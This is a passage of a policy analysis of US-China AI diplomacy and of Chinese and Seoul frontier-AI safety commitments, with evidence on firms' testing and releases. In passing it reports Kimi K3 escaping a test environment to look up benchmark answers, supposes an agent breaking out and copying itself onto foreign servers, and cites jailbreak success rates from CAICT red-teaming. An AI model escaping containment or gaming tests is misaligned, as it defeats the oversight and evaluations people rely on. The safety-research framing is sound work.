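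Xi announced the initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a large diplomatic event that would have taken place anyway, so the timing is only suggestive. Bletchley also required so little of governments that China might have signed without any preparation. The company commitments are a harder test of Singer's pattern. If signing a Chinese text reliably led to signing a foreign one, the five leading developers that signed only the Chinese commitments should have joined MiniMax and 01.AI on the Seoul list by now.

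### One set of talks under two names

Beijing and Washington have had more trouble coordinating their accounts of the intergovernmental AI talks. Asia Society noted that after Trump's visit to China in May 2026, Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement. Concordia AI reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported an exchange only in September, shortly before Xi travelled to Washington.

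The September summit produced two announcements within a day of each other. The American one appeared in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which the first four rows of this table compare. The last two rows cover the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen.

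| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
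| Guardrails | Agreement on "minimum guardrails", according to Trump | More communication and coordination on security risks |
| Military use | Agreement that humans must always take part in decisions, according to Bessent | No mention of a military agreement; Xi says AI must remain under human control |

The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Chinese usage suggests otherwise. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence". Two months later, Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, carried in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), had Xi speaking of AI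 and Trump of "super intelligence".

This was an easy way to save face. Trump could tell Americans that his term had prevailed, and Xi had nothing to explain at home. The two names do no harm as long as both governments apply them to the same systems, but they might not do so in the incident channel. In ordinary English, "superintelligence" means a machine far more capable than people, so a Chinese official who took the word literally could conclude that an accident with an ordinary chatbot was not an "SI incident".

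Beijing also had to reconcile two-way talks with its preference for the UN. On 28 September its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, stressed the UN's central role and, in the same answer, offered to keep talking to Washington on the basis of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's Japanese service. His answer matches a condition that Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, set out in May, that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers. She also wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk frameworks that the United States alone defined.

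The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the first meeting would be, Mao Ning, another foreign ministry spokesperson, referred the question to the responsible department, Wallstreetcn reports.

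Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

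Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but whether that was the promised November exchange depends on what counts as one. Neither Xinhua's account nor the reports of what Trump and Bessent said afterwards mention a separate session of officials, and no exchange of testing methods has come to light.

The results the Americans announced are imprecise. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi thought minimum guardrails were a good idea but "didn't get into the definition". Bessent's claim about military AI is more specific. In the television interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions", then spoke of no "major military operation" without a human.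 A target-selection program on a single drone might be covered by the first phrase but not the second.

In November 2024, by contrast, the Biden administration and Beijing each published the same statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an observer could hold either government to it. The 2026 claim rests only on the American side's word and a phrase about human control that Xi had already used in Shanghai in July. Beijing may well have agreed in private and preferred to say less in public. If so, the two governments could settle the doubt by publishing one matching sentence when the leaders meet again in Miami in mid-December.

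Bessent may have made that a little harder by calling Chinese models "dangerous" in the same interview and saying that attackers were using them. The remark probably pleased his American audience, but Chinese officials could hear it too.

### What climate diplomacy conceded

The United States and China faced a similar problem in climate talks, where the record is longer and the results are public. Before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009, the United States wanted outsiders to check whether developing countries had made their promised emissions cuts. China accepted such checks on foreign-funded projects but refused them on projects it funded itself, which it regarded as a matter of sovereignty.

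The wording of the Copenhagen Accord was a compromise. Developing countries would verify their self-funded actions at home and report on them every two years. The accord also provided for "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines to ensure that "national sovereignty is respected". China agreed to let foreigners examine its reports, and the United States agreed not to call that examination "verification" or suggest that it could lead to a penalty.

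Governments did not agree at Copenhagen on what "analysis" involved, so they spent the next two years deciding. At Cancún in 2010 they agreed that experts would analyse each report and other countries could then ask questions, but nobody would discuss whether a country's policies were appropriate. At Durban in 2011 they adopted guidelines and asked for the first reports by December 2014. China submitted its first report in January 2017, about two years late.

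The checks later grew stronger. The Paris Agreement of 2015 put rich and poor countries under one transparency system, with flexibility for developing countries that need it, and its detailed rules of 2018 provide for expert review of every country's reports. Beijing had already accepted a mild form of outside examination under a name it could defend, which made accepting a firmer form a smaller step. Much else changed in those years, including China's wealth and its air pollution, so the wording explains only part of the shift.

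In Beijing in November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' climate targets at the same time and in matching sentences. After months of private talks, each country stated what it "intends" to do. The United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, and it would try to reach the peak earlier. It would also raise the share of non-fossil energy to around 20% by 2030. China had never given a date for its peak before. In return, Obama accepted a Chinese promise that had a later deadline than his own and was of a different kind.

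This saved face in Beijing but drew criticism in Washington. Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, complained that the deal required China "to do nothing at all for 16 years". The announcement still helped make the Paris Agreement possible, and its phrase about "different national circumstances" reappears there. China's non-fossil share had nearly reached 20% by 2024, and in 2020 Xi brought the promised peak forward to "before 2030". American emissions in 2024 were only about a fifth below their 2005 level, and Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice.

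Careful wording kept China in the arrangement but could not protect it from the result of an American election. An AI commitment that companies sign might survive a change of government better than one that presidents announce, provided the companies do not simply follow White House policy.

### One duty in two texts

Suppose the hosts of the Seoul and Chinese commitments wanted matching texts on the duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. In the drafts below, only the words in italics may differ.

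A Western-led forum might publish this:

> *Building on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, each *signatory* will test every covered model for dangerous capabilities before release. The tests will be run with safeguards switched off and will cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and escape from human control. The *signatory* will send the results to *its government's AI testing centre* at least 14 days before release and publish a summary on the day of release. It will not release a covered model that it has not tested.

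The Chinese text, in translation, might read:

> *In the spirit of the Global AI Governance Initiative, and giving equal weight to development and security*, each *signing enterprise* will test every covered model for dangerous capabilities before release. It will run the tests with safeguards switched off, and they will cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and escape from human control. The *enterprise* will send the results to *the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* at least 14 days before release and publish a summary on the day of release.

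Each host can write its own opening words, since they matter only to the audience at home. The results can also go to different recipients, as long as each has staff who can understand them, so neither company would have to send anything to the rival's government.

Small changes elsewhere would break the match:

| Fixed words | A tempting substitute | What would go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "covered model" | "frontier model" in one text only | A developer some months behind could say the duty does not apply to it |
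| "dangerous capabilities", with the list | "safety" | A company could test for forbidden content and skip weapons |
| "with safeguards switched off" | "in normal use" | The results would reveal little about a model whose weights anybody can download |
| "before release" | "before commercial launch" | Free publication of the weights might not count |
| "will" | "will strive to" | A company that tested nothing could say it had tried |

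Both texts would need the same definitions. A "covered model" could be one that took more than a stated amount of computing to train. "Release" should mean the first time anyone outside the company can use the model or download its weights. Each host should approve the other's translation. When Washington and Beijing established diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese position on Taiwan in the English text, but the Chinese text used *chengren*, which usually means "recognize". The two governments have argued about the difference ever since.

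This duty is light, because a company that has run the tests may still release a model that fails them. A promise to withhold such a model would be much harder to match, because it would need an agreed level of danger as well as an agreed test.

### Does ambiguity only postpone the argument?

Diplomats may choose vague words because they disagree, and the disagreement can return when somebody has to check whether a party has kept its promise. This partly happened after Copenhagen, where negotiators agreed on "consultations and analysis" but left the hard questions to Cancún and Durban. China's first report was also late. But when the argument returned, it had narrowed from whether experts could examine China's reports to how they should do so.

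Delay helped in the climate case because the first check was years away and an unsatisfactory report did no immediate harm. Outsiders could also estimate China's emissions from fuel statistics and satellite data, so they did not have to rely entirely on a vague procedure. For unreleased AI models, outsiders have little information beyond what the company tells them.

The incident channel has no such grace period. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks out of a test and copies itself onto servers in Texas. Officials in Beijing send no alert because they regard this as an internal accident that the company can clean up. American investigators find the program three days later and have to decide whether it is an attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one side could misread a malfunction in this way, according to Concordia AI. The two governments would then be arguing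 over what counts as an "incident" while the Americans were still deciding whether they had been attacked.

The sceptic's objection to ambiguity therefore holds for the words that specify when a party must act and what it must do. Titles, preambles and the order of the two countries' names can stay ambiguous indefinitely, because nobody will have to verify them.

Negotiators can use small trials to find out whether both sides interpret the matched text the same way. Xiao proposes joint or parallel exercises on AI-related risks. Each government could take the same 20 invented incidents, mark separately which ones it would report, and compare the answers. If they agreed on only 11, they would know which nine cases to discuss before a real one occurred. To try out the testing duty, an American and a Chinese laboratory could each apply the text to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public,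 and see whether they reach the same verdict. Neither would have to reveal an unreleased model, and keeping the first round confidential would avoid embarrassment if they disagreed.

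## What firms did after signing

According to ChinAI, CAICT already tests Chinese models but has left most of the companies' names out of its results. This spares the companies embarrassment but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether signing changes what a company does. If companies sign because they like the host and then carry on as before, adding more signatories does not improve safety.

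### How CAICT followed up

By July 2025, four months after CAICT began asking signatories for examples of good practice, its website for the commitments had short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic", with little detail about any individual company. A useful entry on pre-release testing would name a model, describe the attacks testers tried, and report how many worked and what the company changed afterwards, rather than only state that companies use red teams.

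CAICT's own tests are more revealing, though they started narrowly. Its safety benchmark had covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but ChinAI found that the May 2025 update reported only on hallucinations, which are false statements that models present as fact.

In November 2025 CAICT published full results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, three firms that had signed the Chinese commitments 11 months earlier. It rated two models high risk, nine medium and three low, and called the risk from the remaining model "controllable". Concordia AI reports that non-experts who described an attack in words got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced tricks to get past the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

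The signatories promised to test their models, not to reach a particular score, so these results do not show that they broke a promise. But a competent red team would have noticed that a beginner could get attack code about one time in three. Either the companies did not look for this weakness, or they found it and released the models anyway. The safeguards may still have improved after the companies signed, but CAICT's results include no earlier figure for comparison.

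The follow-up has become more demanding since then. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of its benchmark, which Concordia AI calls the most comprehensive overhaul yet. It adds frontier risks, so companies that register for the 2026 round may face questions on topics the commitments barely cover. However, a company that expects a poor result can choose not to register. CAICT also gave loss of control only a "medium-low" priority in its November report, judging it very severe but unlikely soon. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, although CAICT's president had publicly warned about it four months earlier.

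Companies disclose little voluntarily. SemiAnalysis reviewed the nine leading Chinese developers in 2026 and found that they had published safety test results for only 3.6% of their models, according to China Economic Review. Seven of the nine had promised to be open about their models' risks, but a company can keep that promise with a paragraph in the documentation, without publishing any test results.

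Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes the listing documents that Zhipu and MiniMax produced when they prepared to sell shares to the public as a new source on how Chinese developers present safety. Investors can usually sue over a false statement in such a document, so a company has more reason to be accurate there than in a summary for CAICT's website.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline for publishing a safety framework. The deadline was in February 2025, and Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all missed it. Later that year, AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was "patchy". Zhipu still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer index on 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline.

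This is a clearer failure than any under the Chinese commitments, but mainly because the Chinese text sets no deadlines for companies.

The Seoul deadline did affect some Western companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their first frameworks before the Seoul announcement, so on this point they were mostly promising to continue what they were already doing. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI released theirs in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit, though xAI's was only a draft. The timing is fairly good evidence that the promise caused or at least hurried the work. Legal requirements have since become another possible explanation for what these companies publish. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

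MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the deadline, but Zhipu had almost nine months. Zhipu probably faced less pressure than Meta to publish a framework. Journalists, campaigners and legislators in the West read these frameworks and complain when one is missing, whereas Zhipu's regulators and customers in China had little reason to ask for a document it had promised to Britain and South Korea.

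If that is right, it favours a Chinese host, which could press a late company in its own language and has other dealings with it. CAICT has made little use of this advantage because its text specifies neither a document nor a deadline. A Chinese text with a deadline would show whether a domestic audience can get Tencent to produce a document, as a foreign audience apparently did with Meta.

### Grades for Chinese and Western signatories

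The Future of Life Institute's index allows a rough comparison between companies that signed different texts. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered public documents, benchmark results and survey answers on nine companies, and sorted this evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

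| Company | Texts signed | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seoul | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Seoul | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Seoul | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Seoul | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu | Seoul and Chinese | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Chinese | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | Seoul | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
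| DeepSeek | Chinese | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Seoul | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The six Western signatories of the Seoul text average 1.54. Zhipu, the only Chinese company in the index that signed in Seoul, scored 0.88, and the two that signed only at home average 0.67. This ordering slightly favours the Seoul text, but the individual scores show very little connection between which text a company signed and how it scored. Anthropic and Mistral both signed in Seoul and are 2.33 apart, while Zhipu is within 0.01 of Alibaba, which did not sign there.

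The index also gives some credit for signing, since one of its 37 indicators is whether a company joined the Seoul commitments. Zhipu and Alibaba tied, even though Zhipu should also have benefited from answering the institute's survey, which Alibaba did not answer.

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, the domain closest to their shared promise to test models before release. In this domain, the institute looks for tests of dangerous capabilities, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, and external checks. The Chinese commitments don't specifically require any of these, so a company can fail this part of the index without breaking its commitments.

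Zhipu and Alibaba did better on current harms, where both scored higher than Meta. That domain includes indicators for privacy and watermarks, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The Chinese companies seem to do best where they have legal obligations, and reviewers wrote that their ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership". For extreme risks, the reviewers described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

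Between the winter 2025 edition of the index and the summer one, Zhipu's grade fell from D to D-, DeepSeek's fell from D to F, and Alibaba's stayed at D-. The institute added two indicators between the editions, which may partly explain the falls. The index also relies heavily on what companies publish, so it penalizes a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing about it. Alibaba has safety staff in both its model team and its security team, and the reviewers thought it disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

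### Tests of the models themselves

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform evaluates models directly, so a company cannot raise its score by publishing a better policy. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, while safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

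Safeguards can improve while risk rises, because risk also depends on what a model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model complies with 60% of requests for help with an attack and that its help works 10% of the time. A user then succeeds in 6% of attempts. A new model complies with only 40% of requests, but its help works 60% of the time, so a user succeeds in 24% of attempts, four times as often as before. A company could keep every promise it made in 2024 about safeguards while its models became more dangerous.

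Concordia AI's two main results describe trends across the models it tests without separating signatories from other companies. The split between misuse and loss of control resembles the 2025 Framework, which became stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control. But regulators and customers notice misuse first, so companies would probably have worked on it even without the Framework.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

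Moonshot signed neither the Seoul nor the Chinese commitments, yet in October 2026 it gave up some of its model's ability for safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the environments where the model practised tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Filtering training data suits open weights better than refusals do, because teaching a model skills it never learned takes more work than training it to stop refusing.

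The filter had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the filter solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the filter, the score would have risen by 57.2 points, so the filter removed about a sixth of the gain.

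DeepSeek, which is a signatory, has an open model, V4.1-Flash, that scored 85.7% on the same test. The filter moved Kimi from above that score to below it, which is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim. But attackers lost little, because they could use DeepSeek's model instead.

The filter cannot have resulted from a signed promise, but Moonshot was under plenty of outside pressure. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed to stop it from taking part in offensive cyber operations (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*). The same month, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. In August, K3 drew more scrutiny after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

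China's government may also have influenced Moonshot. A week before the release, it proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict tools that find software flaws. The proposal probably came too late to change how Moonshot trained the model. But Chinese officials had already met AI companies to discuss licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report of 7 July. A developer that expected such rules would have had a commercial reason to make its next open model worse at hacking. Moonshot may also have meant what it said.

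### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu signed both texts, so it is the best case for finding an effect of signing. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, in controlled environments. A Concordia AI researcher, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of open weights.

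The model card says that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities developed faster than Zhipu expected. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor. Zhipu must have expected some improvement, because it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

Zhipu published the weights on 28 August, after a delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary guardrails with those at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. Zhipu had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the published weights. The delay was still useful if it gave defenders two weeks to repair flaws before attackers had the model.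 Zhipu had used its models to find more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel.

Zhipu also did not apply the delay to the whole model family. It published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, when it revealed that model's identity on 27 August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). A weaker model may not have needed a delay, but Zhipu has not published a threshold, so nobody outside the company can check how it decided which models to delay.

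The Seoul promise on thresholds was meant for this situation, but Zhipu had published no framework by June. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, or whether two weeks of work had brought the risk back down. The delay is more clearly consistent with the Chinese commitments, because signatories promised only "appropriate" safety measures for open source.

Other causes of the delay are at least as likely. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* names Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies that China's commerce ministry consulted about letting foreign users download model weights. Four months earlier, Anthropic had restricted access to a model capable of hacking, which made such limits look responsible. The delay was also good advertising, since it came with the news that GLM-5.3 had beaten two leading American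 models at finding known flaws.

Personal conviction may have mattered too. Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for international security, notes that Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie and DeepSeek chief executive Liang Wenfeng have both recently emphasized safety evaluation in public. Tang had also signed the call for red lines.

### ByteDance's new department

In August, ByteDance reportedly formed a top-level department for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) places it alongside Seed, the company's research unit. In October, Seed created its own department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The department's head reports to the head of Seed, and its remit includes agent safety and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Yang's *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (2026).

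Seed advertised for ten researchers and promised its safety team about as much computing power as the teams that build its frontier models. It also said it would seek independent testing, as AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports. The promise of computing power matters because a safety team that has to wait for chips until the product teams have finished will probably test very little before a release.

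Of the three companies' actions, Seed's creation of the department comes closest to a clause in the Chinese commitments, in which signatories promise a designated leader and specialized teams for safety. But ByteDance signed through its cloud arm in December 2024, and Seed set up the department 22 months later, which is a long delay if the promise was the cause.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a report that Seed would be the first frontier laboratory in China with a department for advanced AI risks. Yang adds that most Chinese model teams had left this work to their companies' general compliance systems. If so, most of the leading signatories had, at best, relied on compliance staff to satisfy the clause for almost two years.

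Seed gave a commercial reason for hiring alignment researchers. It said in its recruitment post that safety and alignment had become core capabilities that would determine whether companies could deploy models at scale. A bank that lets an agent move money needs to know that the agent will follow instructions, so ByteDance would have a reason to invest in alignment even if AIIA did not exist. Regulators could also have influenced ByteDance, since it took part in the commerce ministry's consultation, but those talks dealt with exports and would not obviously lead a company to hire alignment researchers.

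### Signatories and non-signatories

None of the three companies mentioned either set of commitments in its reported explanation. A company that had acted to keep a promise would have had good reason to say so, because saying so would have pleased the host and had no downside.

The timing also suggests that something other than signing led the companies to act. Zhipu acted in August, ByteDance and Moonshot in October, and DeepSeek published its risk policy in December. One of these companies had signed both texts, two had signed only the Chinese one and Moonshot had signed neither, yet they all acted within about four months. The most likely cause is a change that affected all of them in 2026, such as the rapid growth in models' hacking ability or the threat of new rules in Beijing and Washington.

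Seven of the nine leading developers signed. Counting DeepSeek's policy, three of the seven (43%) took a prominent public step of this kind in the second half of 2026, as did one of the two non-signatories (50%). With so few companies the difference means nothing, and others may have acted more quietly. But if signing had a large effect, the signatories would probably be clearly ahead.

These numbers cannot rule out the possibility that the commitments may have changed what the whole industry regards as normal, including for companies that did not sign. Moonshot competes with signatories for staff and customers, and could have adopted their standards without signing. But this explanation would fit almost any outcome, since signatories and non-signatories would behave alike whether the pledge had influenced everybody or nobody.

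### From pledge to law

Modest pledges might still matter if they help lead to regulation. In 2019 AIIA published a draft pledge on self-discipline for the AI industry, which asked companies to avoid bias and to make their systems controllable and explainable. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, require companies to let users turn off personalized suggestions. Its rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media, which took effect in January 2023, require labels. Singer traces both sets of rules partly to the alliance's work. MIIT issued them jointly with the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies, so the alliance had an obvious way to reach the people who drafted them.

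However, Chinese regulators had other reasons to act. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao caused a privacy scandal, and in September 2020 a magazine investigation described how delivery platforms' algorithms pushed riders to take dangerous shortcuts. The 2022 rules include protections for delivery workers. Regulators might well have written similar rules without any pledge, though AIIA's work probably gave them vocabulary and a sense of what companies would accept.

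For the commitments of 2024 to follow the same path, CAICT would have to turn common practices into tests or standards, and a regulator would then have to make them compulsory. CAICT has begun the first step with its new benchmark. China's main committee for cybersecurity standards has also set up a working group on AI safety, which Concordia AI thinks could speed up national standards. There is less sign that a regulator will make them compulsory. When China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concluded that the article created no new binding obligations for developers. Regulatory interest seems to be growing, though, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks.

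A sceptic would say that the commitments let companies claim to be safe without giving anything up. The generic summaries, the missing frameworks and the weak safeguards found in CAICT's own tests all support this view. A pledge could also do harm if officials cited it to delay regulation. There is no evidence that this has happened in China, and the draft export rules suggest that officials do not consider the pledge sufficient.

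Apart from the examples that companies sent to CAICT, it is hard to identify anything a leading Chinese developer has done so far because it signed the domestic text. The pledge may still affect the law, but two years is too short a time to judge. The first rules came into force a little under three years after the 2019 pledge. At the same pace, rules based on the 2024 commitments would arrive in the autumn of 2027. They would probably appear in the compulsory registration of chatbots. If regulators there begin to ask whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, and use CAICT's tests to find out, the pledge will probably have contributed to a mandatory requirement.
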